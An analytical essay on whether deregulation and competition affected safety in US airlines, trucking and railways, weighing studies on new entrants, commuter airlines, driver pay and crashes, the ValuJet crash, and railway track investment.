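Competition also moves profit from one airline to another, so its effect on safety depends on which airlines lose profit as well as on how much the industry earns. If one airline's margin falls by 5 points and a similar airline's rises by 5, Rose's model predicts almost no change in their combined accidents. The total would rise if small airlines lost profit to large ones, because only the small airlines' safety seems to respond much to profit.

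## New airlines, commuter flights and travellers who stopped driving

Competition can change the safety of travel even if every existing airline spends as much on safety as before, because it changes who carries the passengers. Suppose established airlines have 1 fatal accident per 5 million flights and new airlines have 4. If new airlines operate 10 percent of flights, the average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, an increase of 30 percent. After 1978, new jet airlines won passengers from established ones, and commuter airlines with small aircraft replaced jets in many small towns. Lower fares also attracted people who would otherwise have driven, and driving is far more dangerous than flying.

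### The records of new jet airlines

Critics expected new airlines to be less safe, but Moses and Savage noted that economic theory might suggest the opposite, because a firm without a reputation may spend more than usual on safety to build one.

*Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) provides the most alarming evidence. It measures a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, so a crash that kills half the passengers counts half as much as one that kills them all. Rose gives its results for 1979 to 1986 as 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 entrants, a risk nearly 14 times as high. The average across both groups was 1 in 7.4 million, which implies that entrants operated about 5 percent of flights but raised the average risk by about 60 percent.

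Barnett and Higgins concluded that new entrants had cut progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. They seem to have measured progress by how many flights a passenger could take, on average, before dying in a crash. That number rose from 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 7.4 million in 1979–86, and would have reached 11.8 million without the new entrants. If progress is measured by the fall in the risk of death per flight, the new entrants reduced it by only about a sixth.

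Only three of the 19 entrants had a fatal accident, and each had one. Assuming the three crashes were equally deadly, the entrants' risk would have been about 1 in 2.6 million if two of them had not happened. That is still more than four times the established airlines' risk, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Oster and Zorn also found that newer jet airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 at established ones. But the newer airlines had about the same number of passenger deaths per boarding as the large trunk airlines, partly because one trunk-airline crash, at Chicago in 1979, killed 273 people. The newer airlines' overall accident rate was somewhat higher, but not significantly so.

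Other studies of all accidents were more favourable to entrants. According to Savage, Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 entrants with 20 established airlines from 1982 to 1985. They found no evidence that the entrants were less safe, and weak signs that they spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near midair collisions. William Evans found that, other things being equal, entrants had less than half the accident rate of established airlines. He thought this might be because the FAA watched newly licensed airlines more closely.

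Savage's own figures for 1991 to 1995 are less reassuring. New airlines had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, 50 percent more than the established airlines' 5.05. They also had more near midair collisions, but fewer cases of pilots breaking FAA rules.

In 1996 GAO examined airlines in their first five years of service. From 1990 to 1994, those with large aircraft had 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.30 at established airlines. They flew so little that their rate reflects only about four accidents, at three of the 29 airlines. But they also had 34 incidents, compared with the roughly 15 they would have had at the established airlines' rate.

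| Study | Period | Measure | Entrants' rate relative to established airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | Passenger's risk of death per flight | 14 times |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents | 4 times |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | All accidents | 1.4 times (not significant) |
| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | All accidents | No significant difference |
| Evans | 1970–87 | All accidents, adjusted for other factors | 0.4 times |
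| GAO | 1990–94 | All accidents, large aircraft | 4.5 times |
| Savage | 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents | 1.5 times |

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement in the 1980s. Rose found that more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, but experience made little difference to the total number of accidents. A study of all accidents could therefore miss a weakness in new airlines.

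The results also depend on which airlines count as entrants. World Airways was new to scheduled flights in 1979 but had long flown charters. It made so few flights that its two accidents gave it a rate of more than 51 per million departures. If its Boston accident was one of the three fatal accidents in Oster and Zorn's data, leaving World out would lower the newer airlines' fatal accident rate from 0.90 to about 0.6. Kanafani and Keeler counted Southwest as an entrant and Pacific Southwest as established, although both had flown within a single state before 1978. They also counted Continental and Braniff as entrants because both had restarted after bankruptcy.

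GAO's definition, based on years of service, is a better test of whether inexperience is dangerous. The incident rate of new large airlines more than tripled between their first and second years. FAA officials suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines' ability to train staff and maintain aircraft. The FAA also opened eight times as many enforcement cases per departure against these airlines as against established ones. It inspected them three times as often, which would uncover more violations, but it also opened about two and a half times as many cases per inspection. Ten airlines accounted for three-quarters of the cases. New airlines were therefore probably riskier on average in their early years, mainly because of a minority of them.

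### ValuJet

ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. According to GAO, FAA inspectors found 35 violations in October 1994, including a plane that had made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. The fine for the two most serious violations was $8,500. Another inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations. Through 1994, ValuJet's incident rate was 40 percent above the average for new large airlines, but the FAA inspected it only about a third as often.

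On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), by the government's accident investigators, the NTSB, found that the fire started in the cargo hold, where the plane was carrying used chemical oxygen generators that could still ignite. The report blamed SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, for failing to package and label the generators properly, ValuJet for supervising its contractors poorly, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

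ValuJet had audited SabreTech in February 1996 and asked it to correct several problems, but had received no written reply by the time of the crash. It planned its next audit for 1998. The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors to keep up with ValuJet's growth. His superiors refused because he had enough under a staffing formula that did not account for how fast an airline was growing.

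The case shows how free entry, outsourcing and weak inspection can combine. Free entry let ValuJet expand quickly, and neither its own checks nor the FAA's kept pace. But the rules didn't require any airline to have the smoke detectors that were missing, so competition was at most part of the cause. The FAA had begun a special review of ValuJet in February 1996, and a preliminary report five days before the crash listed 130 findings. ValuJet agreed to stop flying in June and resumed in September with a much smaller fleet. The FAA's own review then recommended inspecting every new airline more closely for at least its first five years.

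### Commuter airlines and the 1978 safety rules

Jet airlines could earn more on busy routes, so after deregulation they left many small towns to commuter airlines. In 1970–78, commuter airlines had 2.65 passenger deaths per million boardings, about seven times the trunk airlines' rate. In 1979–85, the commuter rate fell to 1.27, still more than three times the trunk airlines' rate.

The FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines in 1978, the year Congress deregulated the industry. It raised the requirements for pilot qualifications, training and maintenance, and for the first time specified the minimum equipment that had to be working on each flight. Oster and Zorn's figures suggest that the rules worked. The death rate hardly changed at the 20 largest commuter airlines, many of which probably met the new standards already, but it fell from 13.32 to 4.08 at airlines outside the top 50.

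The causes of the accidents support the same conclusion. Deaths from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, which the new rules addressed most directly, fell by 69 percent, from 2.14 to 0.67 per million boardings. Deaths from all other causes rose slightly, from about 0.5 to 0.6. Better aircraft also helped. Piston engines powered about three-quarters of the commuter fleet in 1978 but only a quarter in 1994, when most of the planes were turboprops. Savage attributes most of the improvement to this change. The newer planes could have reduced equipment failures, but they less easily explain the sharp fall in deaths from pilot error.

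The change from jets to commuter airlines was less dangerous than the averages suggest. In 60 markets that Oster and Zorn studied, the replacement was usually one of the largest commuter airlines, which had only 0.67 deaths per million boardings. Commuter flights also made fewer stops, with an average of 1.30 takeoffs per trip instead of 1.59. Rose multiplied the risks by these numbers:

- jet: 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths per million trips
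- large commuter airline: 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 deaths per million trips

On this comparison, the commuter flight was about 45 percent riskier, rather than three times as risky. Weekday flights in these markets also more than doubled, which attracted people who had been driving to the nearest hub airport. Oster and Zorn put the risk of that drive at 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million trips, so those travellers were safer flying.

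### Savage's estimate of the extra deaths in the air

Savage combined these effects in a rough estimate of deregulation's yearly toll. He assumed that entrants' 145,000 flights a year were 50 percent more dangerous than other flights. At 17.7 deaths per million departures, they caused

0.145 × 17.7 × 0.5 = 1.3 extra deaths a year

He added the 2.5 deaths he attributed to airlines in financial trouble and 5.2 to 8 deaths for passengers who had to fly on commuter airlines instead of jets, for a total of 9 to 12.

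The figure for entrants is the least certain, because the 50 percent comes from data that combine accidents with incidents, which are much more common. If entrants' risk was four times that of other airlines, as in Oster and Zorn's data on fatal accidents, entrants caused about 8 extra deaths a year. With Barnett and Higgins's ratio of nearly 14, the estimate is about 32. The ValuJet crash alone killed 105 passengers, an average of 21 a year over the five years from which Savage took his death rate.

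The commuter figure is probably too high. Savage used the average risk on all small commuter flights, but the larger, safer airlines provided most of the replacement service. Rose's figures above imply about 2 extra deaths a year, rather than 8, among the 8.5 million passengers a year who Savage thought had switched from jets in the early 1980s. His upper estimate also assumes that about 20 million passengers a year in the 1990s would otherwise have flown on jets. Mead, a GAO director, told Congress that airlines with such small aircraft carried about 20 million passengers in total in 1991. Nearly all of them would have had to be former jet passengers, which is implausible.

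### Deaths avoided on the road

Savage compared the 9 to 12 deaths with the 200 to 300 road deaths avoided each year. Fewer road deaths are a benefit of cheaper and more frequent flights, not evidence that competition made airlines more careful.

The road estimate comes from Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*. Using annual data for 1965 to 1988, they estimated that deregulation had lowered real air fares by 8.6 percent and increased flights by 6.7 percent. They also estimated that driving between cities falls by 0.176 percent when air travel becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to petrol, and by 0.092 percent when flights increase by 1 percent. The combined effect is roughly

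0.176 × 8.6 + 0.092 × 6.7 = 2.1 percent less driving

which is close to their own figure of 2.2 percent, or about 9.5 billion miles a year. At the national road death rate, that much driving would have killed about 275 people a year, and at the higher rate for rural roads about 400. Bylow and Savage then reduced both numbers by 24 percent because people of the age and sex of typical airline passengers are safer drivers than average. This left 205 to 307 deaths.

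The effect of extra flights is the weakest step in Savage's estimate. Neither the increase in flights nor its influence on driving was statistically significant, and without this step the estimate falls to about 145 to 220 deaths avoided. The effect on fares was significant only at the 10 percent level. Borenstein and Rose also found that real fares fell about as fast before 1978 as afterwards, which is another reason to doubt that effect. Savage's total also omits the risk on the additional flights. If each car carried two people, moving them to planes would add about 5 deaths a year.

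McKenzie and Warner (1987), in *The Impact of Airline Deregulation on Highway Safety*, made a much larger estimate. They attributed an unexplained 4 percent fall in car travel to deregulation, which implied about 1,700 fewer deaths a year. Moses and Savage objected that the oil shocks of the 1970s could also have changed driving habits. Rose calculated that the estimate would require former drivers to account for most of the growth in air travel, which she found implausible. By the same calculation, Bylow and Savage's estimate requires them to account for only about 14 percent of the growth between 1975 and 1985.

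Even a much smaller road saving than Bylow and Savage estimated would outweigh the harm in the air. On their lower estimate, each 1 percent cut in fares prevents about 17 road deaths a year, even if extra flights have no effect. A fare cut of 0.7 percent would offset the 12 air deaths Savage estimated. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about new airlines and financial trouble, air deaths rise to roughly 50, and fares would have to fall by about 3 percent to offset them.

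## Trucking: rates, driver pay and crashes

Unlike airline passengers, most people who die in truck crashes did not choose the company that carried out the trip. Crashes involving combination trucks (a tractor pulling one or more trailers) killed about 500 truck drivers and 2,800 occupants of other vehicles a year from 2016 to 2021, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). Trucking also has thousands of small firms with thin margins, so if competition erodes safety anywhere in transport, it should do so here.

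Fatal accident rates nevertheless fell after 1980, and the main statistical studies found no overall harm from deregulation. The best reason to doubt this finding is that drivers' pay also fell, and better-paid drivers tend to have fewer crashes.

### The accident record

Moses and Savage report that fatal accidents per million truck miles fell about 15 percent, from 0.064 in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85. The number of car occupants killed in accidents with trucks, per mile of car travel, fell 21 percent between 1978 and 1985.

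The choice between truck miles and car miles matters because deregulation could change the amount of truck traffic. If truck traffic doubled and each truck stayed as safe as before, the crash rate per truck mile would not change, but motorists' risk per car mile would roughly double because they would meet twice as many trucks. Moses and Savage prefer car miles because they want to measure the danger to motorists. Truck miles are better for testing whether trucking firms became less careful. Both rates fell, so the choice does not change the conclusion here.

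Less serious accidents also seem to have become rarer. Firms had to report any accident that caused at least $2,000 of damage, so inflation alone would have pushed up the number of reports. After the Department of Transportation adjusted the threshold for inflation, accidents per truck mile were 31 percent lower in 1985 than in 1978. But firms filed these reports themselves and had a reason to leave out some accidents, though fatal ones are much harder to hide.

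The improvement continued for decades. *Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation* (Corsi, 2012) reports that fatal truck crashes fell from 4.58 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.04 in 2009. This series evidently counts trucks or miles differently, since 0.064 per million is 6.4 per 100 million. Ending in 2009 also makes the improvement look larger, because that was a recession year and federal figures show the rate rising by a third over the following decade.

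Corsi's figures imply an average fall of 4.3 percent a year, but the drop from 0.064 to 0.054 is only about 2.8 percent a year. Safety may therefore have improved more slowly than usual just after deregulation. *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics* (Dammen 2005) cites one study (Daicoff 1988) that found such a slowdown. As with airlines, the record is good evidence that trucking did not become more dangerous, but much weaker evidence that competition did no harm.

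### Safer routes and more traffic

Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argued that earlier researchers had looked at only one way deregulation could affect accidents, which was that lower freight rates could lead firms to spend less on safety. They added two others, firms' new freedom to choose their own routes and changes in the total distance their trucks drove. They estimated the combined effect from accident data, which Dammen says came from California, and found that deregulation had not made the highways less safe and might have made them safer.

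Traynor's doctoral thesis, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, found that the Act had made trucks safer relative to other vehicles. The comparison is useful because better roads and emergency care should help everyone on the road.

Firms' freedom to choose their routes probably explains part of the improvement. Once the ICC stopped dictating detours, firms moved traffic to the interstates, which have the lowest accident rates of any roads. Moses and Savage cite a University of Michigan finding that rural roads other than interstates carried 37 percent of truck travel but accounted for 54 percent of truck deaths, which makes them about twice as dangerous per mile as the rest of the network. Moving 5 percent of all truck travel from those roads to the rest of the network would cut deaths by about 3.6 percent, so the whole 15 percent fall would require moving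 about a fifth of all truck travel. The share would be somewhat smaller if all of that traffic went to interstates, but even then the shift seems too large to be likely.

The better routes count in favour of the 1980 Act, but they confound a test of competition's effect on safety. A firm could have cut its maintenance and still had fewer accidents because its trucks no longer used two-lane roads. Traynor and McCarthy's overall result is compatible with some decline in maintenance that the better routes masked.

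Alexander (1992), in *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*, tested whether the California result held elsewhere. He pooled data from many states, which let him control for lasting differences between them. According to Dammen, he found that deregulation lowered death and injury rates but did not change the overall accident rate. But the Act took effect nationwide at once, so he had no unaffected states to use as a comparison.

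Alexander also doubted that lower wages must make trucking more dangerous. A driver may accept less pay from a firm with safer trucks or better training, so a firm that wants to pay lower wages has a reason to spend more on both. He wanted to see what firms had spent on safety but noted that the data were lacking.

### New safety laws and safer cars

Congress strengthened safety regulation several times in the 1980s. A 1982 law offered the states money for truck inspections, and a 1984 law told the Department of Transportation to set safety standards for firms. A 1986 law introduced tougher tests for truck drivers and barred them from holding licences from more than one state, which drivers with bad records had done to avoid suspension.

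Most of these measures came too late to explain the early fall in accidents. Moses and Savage (1992), in *The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits*, report that states carried out 200,000 roadside inspections in 1984 and over 1.3 million in 1989. The licensing rules began to take effect only after 1986. Speed limits on rural interstates also rose after 1985, and early evidence suggested that this increased accidents. These changes make the later record a poor test of deregulation, but they hardly affect the comparison of 1978 with 1983–85.

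Even the later programmes may have had only a small effect on the national number of crashes. Moses and Savage found that firms improved substantially after inspectors returned to check on earlier failings, but that the audits had no detectable effect on the industry's accident rate. Savage, in *Empirical Research on Truck Safety*, reports that firms selected for enforcement or education reduced their crashes by 43 percent. The government selected about 2,000 of the industry's more than 200,000 firms each year. If those firms had an average number of crashes, a year of the programme would have prevented about 0.4 percent of all crashes.

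People in cars also became more likely to survive a crash, partly because more of them wore seat belts. This reduced deaths without making truckers any more careful. The 1982 law forced states to admit longer and heavier trucks to the interstates, which would have increased deaths if bigger trucks are more dangerous. Nobody has convincingly separated all these influences for the early 1980s.

### Weak firms and new firms

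Comparisons between firms lend more support to the fear that competition harms safety. At a 1987 conference that Moses and Savage summarised, Garland Chow presented evidence that trucking firms close to bankruptcy spent relatively less on safety. According to Dammen, Chow's study found little connection between finances and safety work in general, though financially stronger firms replaced their trucks more often. Both accounts can be right if firms cut safety spending only when close to failure.

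Edward Bruning found that a 10 percent improvement in a trucking firm's return on investment went with 3 percent fewer accidents. If returns fell by 40 percent, as the largest firms' operating margins did between 1980 and 1985, his estimate would imply at least 12 percent more accidents. That is a larger effect than Rose estimated for airlines, but Moses and Savage warned that Bruning's work had statistical weaknesses.

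GAO (1991) found a similar pattern among the larger for-hire firms. Two years after losing money, firms had an accident rate 27 percent above the group's average. The delay makes it less likely that the accidents had caused the losses. Beard's 1992 study, which Dammen describes, used roadside inspections instead of accidents and found that inspectors were more likely to take an unprofitable firm's truck out of service. This is fairly direct evidence that firms under pressure cut safety investment (premise 2), although bad managers could both lose money and neglect their trucks.

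New firms also had higher accident rates. Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara found that firms founded in 1985 had 0.246 accidents per million miles that year, compared with 0.167 for firms founded in 1980–81. In a related comparison, new entrants had accident rates 27 to 33 percent higher than established firms, and the newest entrants had rates nearly 70 percent higher.

Moses and Savage saw a learning curve in these figures and expected the problem to fade as fewer new firms entered the industry. Corsi and Fanara could not link the extra accidents to the kinds of safety violations that might cause them, which suggests inexperience more than deliberate corner-cutting. Some of the apparent learning may not be real, because the most dangerous firms founded in 1980 could have closed by 1985.

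Deregulation created a lasting problem by moving freight to small firms, which are less safe. Savage found that the largest firms had about half the crash rate of the smallest. If a tenth of all mileage moved from the largest firms to the smallest, total crashes could rise by up to 10 percent without any firm changing its behaviour. The National Academies' committee also found, in an analysis of 1,365 firms over 14 years, that larger firms had fewer violations and crashes. It cautioned that the reason might be better management rather than size itself.

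### The case that low pay causes crashes

The economist Michael Belzer has made the strongest case against trucking deregulation. In his account, competition and the decline of unions turned one of the best-paid manual jobs in America into a poorly paid one, and the roads became more dangerous than they needed to be. Real wages in trucking rose by 0.5 percent a year in the 1970s, but Moses and Savage report that they fell by 3 percent a year from 1980 to 1985.

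Ryley and Belzer (2024), in *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance*, cite evidence that most of the extra pay drivers earned before deregulation rewarded skill and experience. Many economists had assumed it was the drivers' share of the old monopoly profits. If the evidence is right, firms that cut pay would lose their better drivers. A well-paid driver also has more to lose from being fired after a crash, much as a firm with a valuable reputation has more to lose from cheating its customers.

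How firms pay drivers may add to the danger. Most long-distance drivers earn a fixed amount per mile and often nothing while they wait to load or unload. A driver who loses three hours at a warehouse can make up the lost income only by driving longer or faster.

In *Paying for Safety*, Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo (2002) tested the link between pay and crashes by comparing more than 100 firms, following 11,540 drivers at the trucking company J.B. Hunt, and surveying drivers at Midwestern truck stops. Ryley and Belzer later studied about 88,000 firms that operated within a single state, using drivers' typical earnings in each area relative to local household incomes.

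| Study | What the researchers compared | Change in crashes with 10% higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| Belzer and colleagues | Total pay and benefits at different firms | −9.2% |
| Belzer and colleagues | J.B. Hunt drivers on different base rates | −34% |
| Belzer and colleagues | Raises for drivers already at J.B. Hunt | −6% |
| Belzer and colleagues | Surveyed drivers on different mileage rates | −21% |
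| Ryley and Belzer | Drivers' relative earnings in different counties | −2% |

All five estimates agree in direction, but they range from 2 to 34 percent. The survey result is weaker than it looks because the statistical model as a whole was not significant, although the effect of pay was. *The association between truck driver compensation and safety performance* (Kudo and Belzer, 2019) also found that drivers with higher mileage pay or employer-provided health insurance committed fewer moving violations.

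Tiredness, the most familiar explanation, does not account for the larger effects. Belzer and colleagues estimated that drivers' average weekly hours rise with pay to 65.1 at 31.4 cents a mile, then fall to 50.6 at 42.1 cents. They concluded that higher pay reduces working hours, but a 10 percent raise would have barely changed the hours of the average driver in their survey, who earned 29.5 cents, just below the rate at which hours peak.

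A federal study of truck crashes published in 2006 linked driver fatigue to 13 percent of the trucks involved. Investigators may have missed some tired drivers, but if the figure is right, a raise could not prevent 21 or 34 percent of crashes just by eliminating fatigue. Most of the difference probably comes from who takes the job and how they drive.

### The pay rise at J.B. Hunt

In February 1997, J.B. Hunt raised pay to reduce crashes and the number of drivers leaving. According to Truck News' *Driver pay linked to safety*, average base pay rose from 26.2 to 33.6 cents a mile, and crashes fell from 1,535 in the 13 months before the raise to 783 in the 13 months after. Drivers covered almost exactly the same distance each month as before, so less driving cannot explain the drop.

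But the company changed its hiring at the same time, from training beginners to recruiting experienced drivers. First-year drivers have more crashes whatever they earn. The drivers' average age rose from 38.0 to 41.6. The National Academies' committee objected that Belzer and colleagues had no figures for the earlier experience of many drivers hired before the raise, and that the company had said it would keep only the safest of them.

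The estimates suggest that higher pay reduced crashes more by attracting safer drivers than by motivating existing ones. Base pay that was 10 percent higher was associated with 34 percent fewer crashes, but a 10 percent raise for a driver already at the company was associated with only 6 percent fewer. Even the smaller figure may be too high, as Belzer and colleagues acknowledge, because the drivers who received raises tended to be safer anyway.

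Belzer and colleagues argue that the distinction may not matter for policy, since the roads are safer either way. That is true if higher pay attracts careful people from other occupations or keeps experienced drivers from leaving trucking. But if J.B. Hunt hired careful drivers away from its rivals, who then had to replace them with worse ones, its own crashes would fall and the national total would barely change.

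The raise also shows that competition does not always lead firms to spend less on safety. Truck News reports that J.B. Hunt recovered at least 80 percent of the cost by having fewer crashes, and it presumably saved on recruitment too. A firm with less money or a shorter planning horizon might have refused to pay the rest, even if the benefit to other motorists made the raise worthwhile. Ryley and Belzer put the average cost of a fatal truck crash at more than $5.6 million in 2023 dollars. The $750,000 of insurance that Congress required in 1980 would cover less than a seventh of that.

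### Replies and newer evidence

Ryley and Belzer's study comes closer to testing whether higher pay across a whole area makes trucking safer, because a firm can't improve the area's average by hiring drivers from its neighbour. Its estimate is much smaller than the one for J.B. Hunt, as we would expect if much of the effect there came from good drivers moving between firms.

But the study's measure of pay has a serious weakness. Median household income varied far more between counties, from about $25,000 to $154,000, than drivers' earnings did, from about $37,000 to $84,000. A high ratio of earnings to household income may therefore reflect a poor county more than a well-paid driver. Poorer counties are often rural and have less traffic, which reduces the chance of a collision, and the study controlled for differences between states but not for local congestion. It also controlled for firms'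 safety violations. If better pay prevents crashes by reducing violations, this control would hide part of the benefit.

One of Belzer's own studies found the opposite. In 2023, he and Ryley repeated the earlier comparison of firms using 2018 data and found that above-average mileage pay went with more crashes. They suggested this was because they had no measure of unpaid time. That may be right, but it shows how much the result depends on what the data include.

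The evidence on unpaid waiting is also disputed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general estimated in 2018 that each additional 15 minutes of delay at a warehouse raises the risk of a crash by 6 percent. The National Academies' committee pointed out that the delay figures came from only 28 firms and that the analysis ignored firm size. Studies that put cameras and sensors in trucks provide better evidence. They found that drivers made more dangerous errors when they combined long hours at the wheel with other work.

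Stricter enforcement of limits on driving hours may also lead drivers to speed. After regulators required electronic devices that record driving time, the share of inspections that found drivers over their legal hours fell by about a third, but speeding violations increased. Drivers who are still paid by the mile and can no longer falsify their logbooks have to cover the same distance in fewer hours to earn the same amount.

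The committee found no convincing evidence that the level or method of pay affects safety. It attributed this to limits in the data, because nearly all long-distance drivers earn by the mile and no source combines their pay, experience and crashes. Its conclusion is a reason to distrust the precise estimates, but it does not show that pay makes no difference.

The national record gives a rough idea of which estimates are believable. By 1984, the middle of the 1983–85 period, real pay was about 11.5 percent lower than in 1980. That would have raised crashes by about 2.5 percent on Ryley and Belzer's estimate, and by about 12 percent on the 2002 comparison between firms. Belzer and colleagues concluded overall that crashes fall by at least 2 percent for each 1 percent of extra pay, which implies an increase of about 28 percent.

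If the largest of these effects was real, the fatal accident rate would have fallen by 6.7 percent a year from 1978 to 1984 without it, much faster than the long-run average decline of 4.3 percent. If the 12 percent effect was real, the rate would have fallen by 4.6 percent a year without it, which is quite plausible. Recession and the decline of unions also held down pay, so deregulation caused only part of any increase in fatal accidents from lower pay. But lower pay could have caused a meaningful number of deaths in the early 1980s even as the accident rate continued to fall.

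## Railways, and the pooled evidence across transport

Deregulation cut trucking firms' profit margins but made US railways more profitable. Railways therefore help separate the effect of economic freedom on safety from that of financial pressure, which critics of competition often treat as the same thing. Railways became safer after 1980, as the argument that thin margins erode safety predicts, but economists still disagree about how much of the improvement deregulation caused.

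### Decay under regulation

In *Deregulation and Safety*, Savage (2003) blames ICC rules for the railway industry's decline. Railways could not negotiate prices with individual customers, so they lost traffic to trucks, pipelines and river barges. They also had to keep running trains on rural branch lines long after most of the traffic had gone. Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry, went bankrupt. According to *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, nine railways were bankrupt before the reform, and the industry's return on investment averaged about 2 percent in the 1970s.

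Safety deteriorated along with the finances. Railways neglected their track just as heavier freight cars came into service, and broken rails caused many more derailments. The death rate among railway employees rose in the 1960s after falling for decades, and began to fall again only in 1973. The number of accidents caused by track defects per mile of track rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978. This is the clearest case in transport of firms cutting safety investment because they were short of money (premise 2). But they were short of money because regulation prevented them from responding to competition from trucks.

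After the Staggers Act, railways' return on investment rose to about 7 percent. They spent $364 billion on capital improvements and maintenance between 1980 and 2002, and the train accident rate fell by 68 percent. Inflation-adjusted freight rates, which had risen by nearly 3 percent a year in the five years before 1980, then fell by 1 to 2 percent a year. Railways could charge less and still earn more because they had become much more productive. The researcher Carl Martland estimated that about 80 percent of the savings went to customers.

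The number of major railways in North America also fell from more than 40 in 1980 to seven by 2003, mainly through mergers. The railway record is therefore better evidence about how money affects safety than about the effect of competition.

Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, compared injury rates among railway, trucking and airline employees with those in manufacturing from 1973 to 2001. Railway workers had the lowest rate of the four groups in 1973. Their rate rose quickly through the 1970s, began to fall in 1980 and was again the lowest by the mid-1990s. Rates in trucking and aviation barely changed.

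The comparison with manufacturing helps rule out general improvements in workplace safety as the cause of the railways' recovery. The trucking result is also evidence against the idea that lower profits always harm safety, though the data leave out many self-employed drivers. But crashes caused fewer than one in nine injuries in railways and trucking, so these figures mostly reflect everyday hazards such as falls and lifting.

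### How much deregulation contributed

*The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* (Ellig and McLaughlin, 2016) made the strongest claim for deregulation. Accidents at the large freight railways fell from 2,292 per 100 million train-miles in 1978 to 358 in 2013, and Ellig and McLaughlin attributed about 89 percent of the fall to the Staggers Act. They measured regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in federal rules, separately for the ICC's economic rules and the safety rules of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). Additional safety rules were associated with fewer accidents before the Act, but made no detectable difference afterwards.

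The estimate has a weak baseline. It uses only three years of accident data from before the Act took effect, beginning with 1978, the worst year. The regulation counts are the same for all eight railways in the study, so the estimated effect of rules before the Act depends on at most five yearly values.

The 89 percent figure also leaves out part of the model. The full paper is attached to McLaughlin (2022), in *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties*. In its simplest version, the Act changed the 2013 accident rate per 100 million train-miles by

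−1,839 + 1.13 × (safety rules) − 0.43 × (economic rules)

The last two terms appear because, in the model, the Act can change the effect of each rule. Ellig and McLaughlin counted only the first term, which amounts to assuming there were no rules. At the average amounts of regulation in their data (3,775 and 3,224), the formula gives an increase of about 1,040 accidents. That result is not believable either, because it assumes that without the Act, each new safety rule would have kept preventing as many accidents as in the late 1970s, which would eventually have pushed the accident rate below zero. The model therefore cannot support 89 percent or any other precise share.

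A simpler test, limited to the three years on either side of the Act, does not help. Ellig and McLaughlin describe its results as similar, but their equation implies that the accident rate was slightly lower in 1981 than before the Act and higher in 1982 and 1983.

Both authors worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, and have drawn policy conclusions from the study. McLaughlin's *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin* uses it to oppose crew-size and inspection requirements in a 2026 bill. McLaughlin also used it in a 2022 comment opposing a rule that would have made railways hand over freight cars to competitors at a customer's request. The comment warned that the rule would discourage investment and so reduce safety. Because the rule was meant to increase competition between railways, this warning is close to the critics' own argument.

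*Changes in Railroad Track Accident Rates* (2002) gives better evidence that investment improved safety. It covers 1983 to 1994 and found that track investment significantly reduced track accidents. Federal regulation had no significant effect, whether measured by inspections, violations or defects. But the data begin after the Staggers Act, so the study cannot show that deregulation caused the investment. It may also understate the effect of inspections, because if an inspector finds a worn rail and the railway replaces it, the new rail counts as investment.

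Savage doubts that anyone can separate the two influences, because track spending and inspections rose together from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Safety regulators argued in 1995 that railways "simply had the money" by then to do what the FRA wanted. Both explanations could be right, since an inspector's order achieves little at a bankrupt railway, and a profitable railway might not repair its track unless an inspector ordered it to.

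The timing suggests that deregulation was not the only cause of the decline in accidents. Collisions and derailments peaked in 1978, two years before the Staggers Act and four years before the large increase in track spending began. Federal inspections increased sharply after 1978. A 1976 law had already loosened some economic controls, so deregulation could have contributed to the early improvement, but the increase in track spending came too late to explain it.

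Railways also became safer by doing less switching, the dangerous work of moving freight cars between trains in yards. In 2019, crews at the largest railways had 2.7 times as many casualties per hour when switching as in normal running. The share of train-miles spent on switching and other yard work fell from 30 percent in the mid-1970s to about 11 percent in 2003, as more trains carried a single cargo directly to its destination.

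Savage reports that 70 percent of collisions and 60 percent of derailments happen in yards and sidings. As a rough calculation, if yards account for 65 percent of all accidents and 11 percent of train-miles, each yard mile is about 15 times as dangerous as a mile elsewhere, and the fall in yard work alone would have halved the accident rate. If the 65 percent applies to the 1970s instead, the reduction is about a third. Collisions and derailments fell by 75 percent, so better track and other improvements must also have contributed.

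Deregulation encouraged some of this change by ending rules that let customers force railways to hand cars over to another line. But railways reduced switching largely because it was expensive, so the improvement does not show that richer firms chose to give up more money for safety.

The removal of bad lines could also exaggerate the improvement in safety. After 1980 railways abandoned loss-making routes or sold them to small companies, which Ellig and McLaughlin's data exclude. If 5 percent of a railway's train-miles were on decayed lines with five times the usual accident rate, dropping those lines would cut its average accident rate by 17 percent without any repairs. Travellers and workers would benefit if the lines closed, but if a small railway took them over, the danger might move there too. But branch lines carried too little traffic to account for most of the improvement.

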